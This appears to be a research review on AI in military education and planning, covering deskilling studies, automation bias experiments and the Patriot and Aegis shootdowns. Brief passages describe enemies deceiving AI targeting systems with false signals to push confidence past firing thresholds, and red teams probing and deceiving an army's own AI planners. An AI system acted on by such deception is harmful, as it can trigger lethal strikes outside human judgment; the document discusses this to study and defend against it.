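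The school trained a small number of specialists, whose posts were easy to cut. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners in general to learn to test AI, which would be harder to abolish but would leave far less than 18 weeks for each officer. Criticizing a machine is easier in one respect than criticizing a superior, because the machine has no rank and doesn't write performance reports. That advantage disappears once a general likes the machine's plan. Hoffman recalls an early lesson from the school, "You can't red team in the Führerbunker." An officer may know how an AI planner fails and still keep quiet, so the school's techniques for countering groupthink would be worth teaching alongside the technical ones.

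### Limits set before the fighting

Testing a plan takes time that a commander may not have. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional lieutenant colonel whose AI system has been right for a week. It reports a drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7 percent confidence and gives her 60 seconds to authorize fire. Jamming keeps her from checking with the unit on the ground. By then it is too late to seed errors or compare models.

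Sam White, deputy director of the War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026) that commanders must make such decisions earlier. The OODA loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American strategist John Boyd made famous. White thinks AI is collapsing this cycle into two steps, prediction and action. Once a prediction passes a set level of confidence, the system acts without a human decision. He says some air defenses, including the Phalanx gun and Iron Dome, already work this way, and he expects the approach to spread to the planning of operations.

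White wants commanders to decide in advance how confident they must be to act, demanding near certainty in a murky crisis and accepting less in a fast defensive fight. Acting does less expected harm than holding fire when the probability of a real attack is above C / (C + M), where C is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from failing to act on a real attack. If a mistaken strike could start a war and would be 99 times as harmful as holding fire during a real attack, the threshold is 99 percent. If a ship would lose four times as much by holding fire during a real attack as by wasting its interceptors on a false alarm, the threshold is 20 percent.

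The calculation works only if the system's confidence is accurate, so that attacks it rates 99 percent likely are real 99 times in 100. A good record in exercises doesn't guarantee this in war, because an enemy can feed the system false signals that raise its confidence. White recognizes the danger of deception and proposes automatic cutoffs, with restraint as the default when the system is uncertain. But a successful deception may push the system's confidence past even a high threshold.

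He also fears that two automated forces could trigger reactions in each other. His example is the stock market's "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. In a war, limiting one's own system can't fully prevent this, because the other side sets the limits on its own machines.

White wants commanders to order random audits in which staffs reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. Students could practice these audits in school as part of defending a plan. He also wants specialized teams to probe and deceive the Army's own AI before an enemy does. He doesn't say where their members would learn to do this, and the Army no longer funds the school that used to train its red teams.

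## Whether using AI weakens the thinking of experienced officers

Lacey says AI sharpens the thinking of adult professionals, while his critics fear it will erode those professionals' judgment. They may have different effects in mind. An officer can think less during a task because a tool does part of it, fail to learn a skill because the tool always did that work, or lose a skill she once had. Evidence for one effect is often poor evidence for the others.

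### Offloading, never-skilling and deskilling

Cognitive offloading happens while an officer is using AI for a task. Deskilling and never-skilling show up later, when the officer has to work without it. Deskilling is a risk for experienced officers because it means losing a skill they already have, while never-skilling is a risk for beginners, who may not develop the skill at all.

Augier and Porchia take these terms from a medical paper, along with a fourth, mis-skilling. It means that using AI reinforces a wrong way of doing things. For example, a student who always wargamed against a simulated enemy that ignored bridges might learn to leave bridges unguarded. Augier and Porchia expect that officers who rely on AI for analysis or planning will get less experience with ambiguity and complexity, and that their judgment will suffer. This is a reasonable extrapolation from studies of students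 and other professions, but they have no measurements of officers.

Researchers can test for never-skilling by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without AI, then testing everyone without it. To detect deskilling, they have to measure experts' unaided work before and after they start using AI. Scores achieved with AI are a poor substitute for these unaided tests. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants' scores with AI consistently overstated how well they did alone afterwards. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

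The best-known study of offloading at work is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But the survey relied on people's own accounts, so it can't show whether anyone's ability changed. Someone who trusts AI with routine email may also be right to think less about that task.

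### The Turkish experiment

The strongest evidence of never-skilling comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, for which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave math students at a high school in Turkey access to GPT-4. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced it and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

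The classes differed only in how they practiced. Some used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The remaining classes used their notes and textbooks.

During practice, the textbook classes averaged 28 out of 100. Scores were about 14 points (48 percent) higher with GPT Base and 36 points (127 percent) higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the textbook classes averaged 32, and the GPT Base classes scored about 5 points (17 percent) lower. The GPT Tutor classes did about as well as the textbook classes. The guarded tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook, despite their much higher practice scores.

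The message that GPT Base users sent most often was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT Base the same thing, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But its errors don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. The researchers found little sign that students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the matching practice problem wrong, and they concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch. A more accurate model might not solve this problem, and students could rely on it even more.

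The students also misjudged what they had learned. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work. This weakens Lacey's case, which rests largely on his students' belief that AI improves their thinking.

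The exam followed the practice almost immediately, so the experiment can't show how long the loss lasted. Two larger studies cover longer periods but lack random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on math word problems in proctored tests, while their unproctored scores appeared to improve. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimates that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores.

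### Lacey's Harvard example

Lacey relies on a more encouraging trial. He wrote in Small Wars Journal that Harvard physics students with AI tutors learned the material in half the time classroom students took, and retained twice as much of it "in later testing". Published accounts of the trial don't support the retention claim.

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues ran the two-week trial in the fall of 2023 with 194 students in an introductory physics course, and published it in 2025. In the first week, half the students learned a topic in class while the others learned it from an AI tutor in their dorms. The groups switched for the second week's topic. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that average scores after the lesson were 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, and that learning gains were about double with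 the tutor. For both to be true, students must have started at about 2.8 and gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class, although the final scores differed by only 22 percent.

Jill Barshay explains in KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* that the students took these tests at the beginning and end of each session. Neither account mentions a later test, and a test at the end of a lesson doesn't measure retention, which is what a student still knows after days or weeks. Lacey's "half the time" also goes beyond Barshay's report that the students took less time.

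Using the tutor was also very different from the unlimited AI use Lacey allows in his classes. Kestin's team gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to keep its answers to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom. The team argues that unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. Their tutor had more in common with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base.

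It also resembles Lacey's proposal for two hours of AI lessons each morning, with a test before students can move on. The trial is good evidence that a carefully built tutor can introduce a subject that has known answers. But Kestin wants the tutor to prepare students for class, and he doesn't think the results justify replacing human teachers. Few of the problems in a strategy seminar are basic, and Kestin told Barshay that the tutor showed promise as a homework assistant on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

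Lacey could have found better evidence on retention elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, undergraduate medical students remembered more after studying with AI than after studying traditionally. The advantage was 0.68 standard deviations right after the lesson, 1.39 after about a week and 1.01 after a month. An effect this large from a change in study method needs to be replicated, and an earlier study of ChatGPT found the opposite for memory. But the paper gives a plausible explanation, which is that the students questioned the AI repeatedly, asked it for clarification, and practiced recalling the material. An officer could study international law or the geography of the western Pacific in much the same way.

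### Trials with adults

Lacey would object that much of this evidence comes from teenagers rather than officers. Several trials published in 2026 tested adults, with mixed results.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more alone. The AI group solved 71 percent of the last three problems, against 77 percent for the group that never used AI. Bad answers from the AI can't explain the difference, because it already had the correct solutions. An earlier version of the experiment found a much bigger gap, 57 percent against 74, but its method of excluding participants probably kept more weak solvers in the AI group.

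How people used the AI seemed to matter. Of those who had it, 61 percent said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the problems when they later worked alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about as many as the control group. The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89 percent, well above the control group's 77 percent, although both groups had worked unaided. These two groups probably differed in ability or determination. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers, so their higher score is not clear evidence that asking for hints protects people's skills.

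*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used a task much closer to staff work. In the study, 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 received an email from an imaginary boss, analyzed several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions about what had caused the problem and what the material contained.

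AI greatly improved the replies, and once it was taken away, people who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. Less educated participants kept a small part of their gain, about 0.17 standard deviations. More educated participants, who resemble officers more closely, showed no clear gain or loss. Heavy users of the assistant wrote good replies with or without much effort of their own, but only those who had worked hard did substantially better on the later questions. A commander would therefore have trouble telling from a good staff paper how hard the officer had worked on it.

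The two trials' results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same however well they did, while the Argentine participants could earn up to about $18 for good work, including on the final questions. Officers may be more like the Argentine participants because their reputations and careers give them a reason to do well. But the final questions in the Argentine trial were about the problem participants had just worked on, and Cruces and colleagues don't present them as a general test of skill. The trial shows that participants understood their own replies reasonably well, but not whether they could have handled a new problem without AI.

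*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a smaller trial with programmers, is closer to the situation of a mid-career officer. It tested how developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year, but none of them knew the library, Trio. They were competent programmers learning a new tool, like a major who has run a battalion's operations and now has to plan a campaign.

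In a trial run by Anthropic researchers, developers who had AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is the skill developers would most need for checking AI-written code. Officers would need a similar skill to find the mistake in an AI planner's course of action. Scores varied with how developers used the AI. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40.

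In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), users who stayed mentally involved while AI helped them did better alone afterwards, though the study's design couldn't establish that their involvement was the cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. AI improved their accuracy while they had it, but they were no better at the start of later sessions, and over several weeks they became less accurate on new claims that they judged immediately after using it. Lacey's students, who check his claims with AI during class, may likewise be catching his mistakes without improving their own ability to spot errors.

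### Endoscopists with and without their AI

All these trials involved people learning something or doing a short task. Deskilling is harder to study because researchers have to find experts and follow them for months. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced such a system. They looked only at procedures done without AI and measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. This rate fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinical reasoning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that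 the comparison covered 795 procedures before and 648 after.

These doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI use caused the drop, because other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Sánchez considers the evidence too limited to establish how large or lasting such losses are.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. These differences could be due to chance.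 The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Three of the experienced doctors got worse between the first and last phases and three got better. Several of the less experienced ones did very few procedures in the last phase, in one case only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to get worse at finding polyps themselves.

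Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the conflicting results. Budzyń's team measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the AI was gone. Deskilling may therefore be real but temporary. That would be much less reassuring to a division headquarters than to a hospital planning to remove its AI. A staff that plans with AI every day and loses its network overnight is in the position of Budzyń's doctors, and would have to plan unaided that same morning, with no time to recover its skills.

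Spotting polyps is also very different from planning a campaign. Spotting polyps is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week, and the AI in these studies marks images rather than writing text. Planning skills could fade faster because officers practice them less often, or more slowly because they depend on general knowledge.

### The officer of forty

A war college student is an expert in some subjects and a beginner in others. A lieutenant colonel who has spent 20 years in the infantry and commanded a battalion risks deskilling if she lets AI draft a battalion attack order. But she has years of practice and would probably notice a bad scheme of maneuver, and the Norwegian results suggest that she might regain a lost skill.

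That afternoon her seminar discusses how economic pressure might deter an invasion of Taiwan, and she has never worked on economic policy. If she has AI write her analysis, she may never learn to do it herself, a problem called never-skilling. She would have no earlier skill to recover, and she lacks the knowledge to notice what the analysis leaves out.

Lacey's point that officers have worked without AI for their whole careers answers the first danger well. It does little to address the second, because her career didn't teach her economics. Campaign planning is also unfamiliar to most majors at a staff college. Aich observed at Quantico that strong planners caught AI errors that weak planners missed, which suggests the same division.

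The evidence supports using AI to explain, question and criticize, and counts against having it supply finished answers in subjects an officer is still learning. But only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned people to an open or a guarded chatbot. In the adult trials, people chose how to use the AI, so the best results may have come from people who would have done well anyway. A college that requires its students to ask for hints may therefore see less benefit than people did in those trials.

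Some of what Lacey's students do looks promising by this standard. Officers do the thinking first when they have AI argue against their own conclusions or criticize their written answers to a case study. Using AI to produce an essay and slides in under half an hour is much closer to what the GPT Base students did. AI summaries of readings fall somewhere in between. They may help an officer review a book she has read, but if she reads only the summary, she has to trust that it includes what mattered.

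The trials support Woessner's checkpoints much better than the long period without AI at the start of a course that his calculator comparison might suggest. The Harvard students were beginners in the topics they studied, and they learned more with a well-designed AI tutor than in class. Students in Turkey took an exam without the chatbot, and only their scores showed the loss in learning. Even after the exam, they misjudged how much they had learned, and officers may be no better at judging themselves.

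No study of officers has yet measured how well they plan without AI before and after a year of using it. Nor has anyone measured whether AI affects tactical and strategic thinking differently, or how it affects a staff working as a group. The longest AI session in the adult experiments lasted well under an hour, while a staff college course lasts ten months. The effects could accumulate over that time, or officers could learn to use AI in ways that avoid them.

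A college could test this by having officers write one mission analysis without AI in their first week and another in their last, and randomly assigning seminars to open or guarded AI in between. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a loss of about 0.74, like the programmers', would take roughly 30 officers per group. Detecting the 0.2 in the second fractions experiment would take 400 per group, and the Army War College's whole class of 400 would provide only 200. The number needed would be higher still because officers in the same seminar influence one another. Adjusting for ability using the first-week scores would reduce it. If it were still too high, colleges would have to pool several classes, and the AI would change from one class to the next.

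## Whether learning about AI makes people defer less

An officer who keeps all her planning skill can still accept a bad plan because a machine proposed it. Courses try to prevent this by telling students how AI fails, having them practice with an AI planner until they know it well, or letting the planner give them a wrong answer and showing them afterwards that they accepted it. One lesson can include all three methods, but they seem to have different effects on how much students defer later, and practice with a planner that is nearly always right may even increase deference.

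People who learn about AI could defer to it less because their judgment has improved or because they have become more skeptical of AI in general. Researchers can tell the difference only if they count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice, and few researchers count both.

### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers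 randomized whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, their programming experience, and their use of applications they recognized as AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and well-informed people know when to check its advice.

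The drop at the highest scores is smaller than it looks, because the 16 percent appears to come from extending the fitted curve to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the published formula gives about 19 percent. The best-informed people therefore relied on AI about as much as those who knew nothing about it.

But they may have relied on it more wisely. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were correct, which is no better than chance. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70 percent were correct. This difference is the study's best evidence that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad.

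Skill at the task itself also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time. Aich saw a similar pattern among the planners at Quantico.

Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random, but they couldn't assign people's background in AI. People who have learned to program probably differ from others in many ways, so the curve doesn't show how taking a course would change how much an officer defers to AI. They also ran the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

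Knowing more about AI may make people less keen to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several countries and six further studies that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to it. People who knew less were also more likely to see AI as magical. Longoni and her co-authors trace this to awe at a machine doing things that seem to require uniquely human qualities, which presumably include planning a military campaign. Beliefs about how capable, ethical or dangerous AI is didn't explain the difference in openness.

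This seems to contradict Horowitz and Kahn, whose least informed participants were wary. But an officer can be happy to use an AI planner and still keep her own view when it disagrees with her. A class that makes AI seem less magical could reduce officers' enthusiasm without teaching them to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### The cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to their West Point cadets. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking carefully, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians of similar age and education. Because only about half of these rounds contained wrong advice, the researchers estimate that cadets followed the AI about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 percent.

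The researchers suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt it, because the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for AI background, and AI background didn't predict who followed bad advice. Something else may explain the gap, such as military training in general or how West Point selects its students.

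The cadets' place on the earlier curve is also unclear. They averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the AI background score. In the raw averages from the nine countries, reliance peaks at around 0.2, which would put the cadets well past the peak. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which would put them among the people most inclined to rely on AI. A college therefore couldn't use this curve to decide how much its students need to know about AI.

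The cadets did respond more sensibly than the civilians to information about how well an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to tested advisers is a good habit for a headquarters, but it didn't help in the experiment, where advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others.

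Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of rounds. These figures probably don't measure rejection, because the count seems to treat keeping a correct answer as rejecting advice. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers count 229 of these as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those 258 rounds their first answer was probably already right and matched the AI's advice. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were also too reluctant to take good advice.

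### Doctors who had taken the course

Medicine offers a closer parallel to an AI course for officers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted the AI.

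Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

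Physicians in the trial were still open to bad advice after 20 hours of instruction, some of it on critical evaluation. This doesn't show that the training failed, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have followed the errors more often.

The same group had already found large benefits from AI when nobody tampered with the advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training diagnosed up to six cases each. Those with the language model scored 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent in about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they evidently didn't get all they could from it. But LUMS, the university where Qazi teaches, reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases,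 which involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

The course may not explain the physicians' gains, even though AI hardly helped in a similar trial that didn't require one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that trial, which involved 50 American physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The Pakistani physicians scored only 43 percent unaided, so AI had much more room to improve their work. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the course to some physicians and not to others, then test both groups with sound and flawed advice.

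For now, the two Pakistani trials suggest that trained people can still defer to AI too little or too much. Physicians with 20 hours of training did worse using a good model than the model did alone, and others with the same amount of training followed a sabotaged model.

### Letting the machine fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared only warning people about a machine's failures with also letting them experience some. The researchers had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, then got an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly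 for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had met missed faults in training. The warned students learned more from this miss than from the warning. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 percent of them failed to notice, which was almost as good as the other group.

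On the last fault, the aid did raise the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had seen the aid miss faults did no better than those who hadn't. They had learned to watch for faults it didn't report, but were no more careful about the diagnoses it gave. Most of the students who got this wrong hadn't fully checked the diagnosis, but one in five had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong and followed it anyway.

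An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

This partly supports having students make AI planners fail in class, because it suggests that seeing a few failures need not make officers suspicious of everything. But instructors have to choose the failures carefully. A major who has caught an AI planner's wrong fuel figure may get better at checking figures and still overlook a bridge the planner left out.

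The experiment was small, and it tested the students right after training, so it can't show whether the lesson would last until graduation. The reported results also don't show whether the students rejected any correct diagnoses.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. But training can be useful without preventing the bias entirely. Most colleges would welcome a lesson that cut the share of officers missing an error from 80 percent to 18, even if it worked for only one kind of error.

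### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's experience with its Patriot air defense system shows what can happen when crews learn to trust automation too much. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where it is easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

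John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says the 1991 Gulf War led the Army to trust the system's automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley warned against trusting the automatic mode in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

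During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. After the first shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired and destroyed the F-18. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. Better teaching about the system might have helped if the officer didn't know the mode, but it would have done less to stop him from forgetting it.

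Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and failing to prepare its crews to supervise it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, and that critics faulted the training for rote drills that left little room for judgment. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target. Hawley had warned the Army and might be inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right, but a 2005 Defense Science Board review also found fault with how the Army operated Patriot, as well as with the system's displays and software.

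The report contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defense system, which has similar automatic functions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be malfunctioning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Navy as biased toward human decisions and the Army as biased toward the system. They also note that the Navy's approach didn't stop the crew of the USS Vincennes from rejecting Aegis's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655.

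The manual is weak evidence about that crew's training, because the Navy issued it three years after the shootdown. Its advice is also only partly cautious. It tells sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no friendly response, but if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", so sailors who followed it in a hurry would shoot despite doubting the equipment.

The two services also differed in much more than training. Hawley says Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which crews could intervene, while Aegis crews could automate identification and firing separately. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles in skies full of friendly aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when the airliner approached, a year after an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. Both services had used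 their systems successfully for years. Because there were few disasters and the services differed in so many ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. But it does suggest that a military that teaches its people to trust themselves over the machine can still make fatal mistakes of a different kind.

### Errors, blame, time and first impressions

One feature of training that could explain why some people defer more than others is how often the machine is wrong while they are learning. Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Patriot crews could look back on the Army's success against Scuds. In a mammogram study that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was an AI, then forty more, of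 which twelve were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46. The study had no group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much the first ten correct suggestions contributed.

Ordinary practice with a good AI planner has a similar drawback, because students may see few errors or none. If the planner is wrong one time in twenty, a student who reviews twenty recommendations has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.95²⁰). If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the chance is about 82 percent. As planners improve, instructors will have to plant more of the errors themselves. Too many planted errors could teach students to expect failure, so it would make sense to tell them afterwards how often the real planner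 is wrong.

People may also defer because of how blame is assigned. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battalion because he hadn't stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. But an officer would also be blamed for stopping a shot if a real missile then got through. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal, and in automatic mode an officer lets the machine fire by doing nothing. Instructors could counteract this by making students justify accepting a recommendation as fully as rejecting one, and by grading both kinds of mistake.

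Time pressure makes checking harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, though those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most headquarters. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Students who always have an afternoon to examine an AI's plan won't learn which checks to make when they have five minutes.

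According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when the machine's output is harder to verify, and explanations from the machine don't consistently help. That is discouraging for planners, who can't quickly check that nothing is missing.

Finally, it matters whether people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the recommendation first. Physicians were especially likely to defer when a language model's explanation came first. The West Point cadets had to identify each aircraft before they received any advice, which may be one reason they followed so little of the bad advice. The physicians in Qazi's trial could consult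 ChatGPT at any time. At the Army War College, a team that got a plan from Donovan early in its game had trouble abandoning it.

A drawback of answering first is that people can become attached to their own answer, as they can to the machine's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who ignored correct advice may simply have been confident in their original choice. An exercise should therefore include cases in which the student's first answer is likely to be wrong and the AI's is right.

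### Two hours at Fort Leavenworth

Before the wargame in November 2025, majors at Fort Leavenworth had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overruling the agent. That was enough to start using the tool, but it probably did little to protect them from its mistakes. Qazi's physicians had ten times as much training and still followed planted errors. In Berlin, the students who had received only a warning mostly missed the first failure, even though they had spent hours learning to find faults by hand. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to teaching, a short introduction could make a complete beginner rely on AI slightly more.

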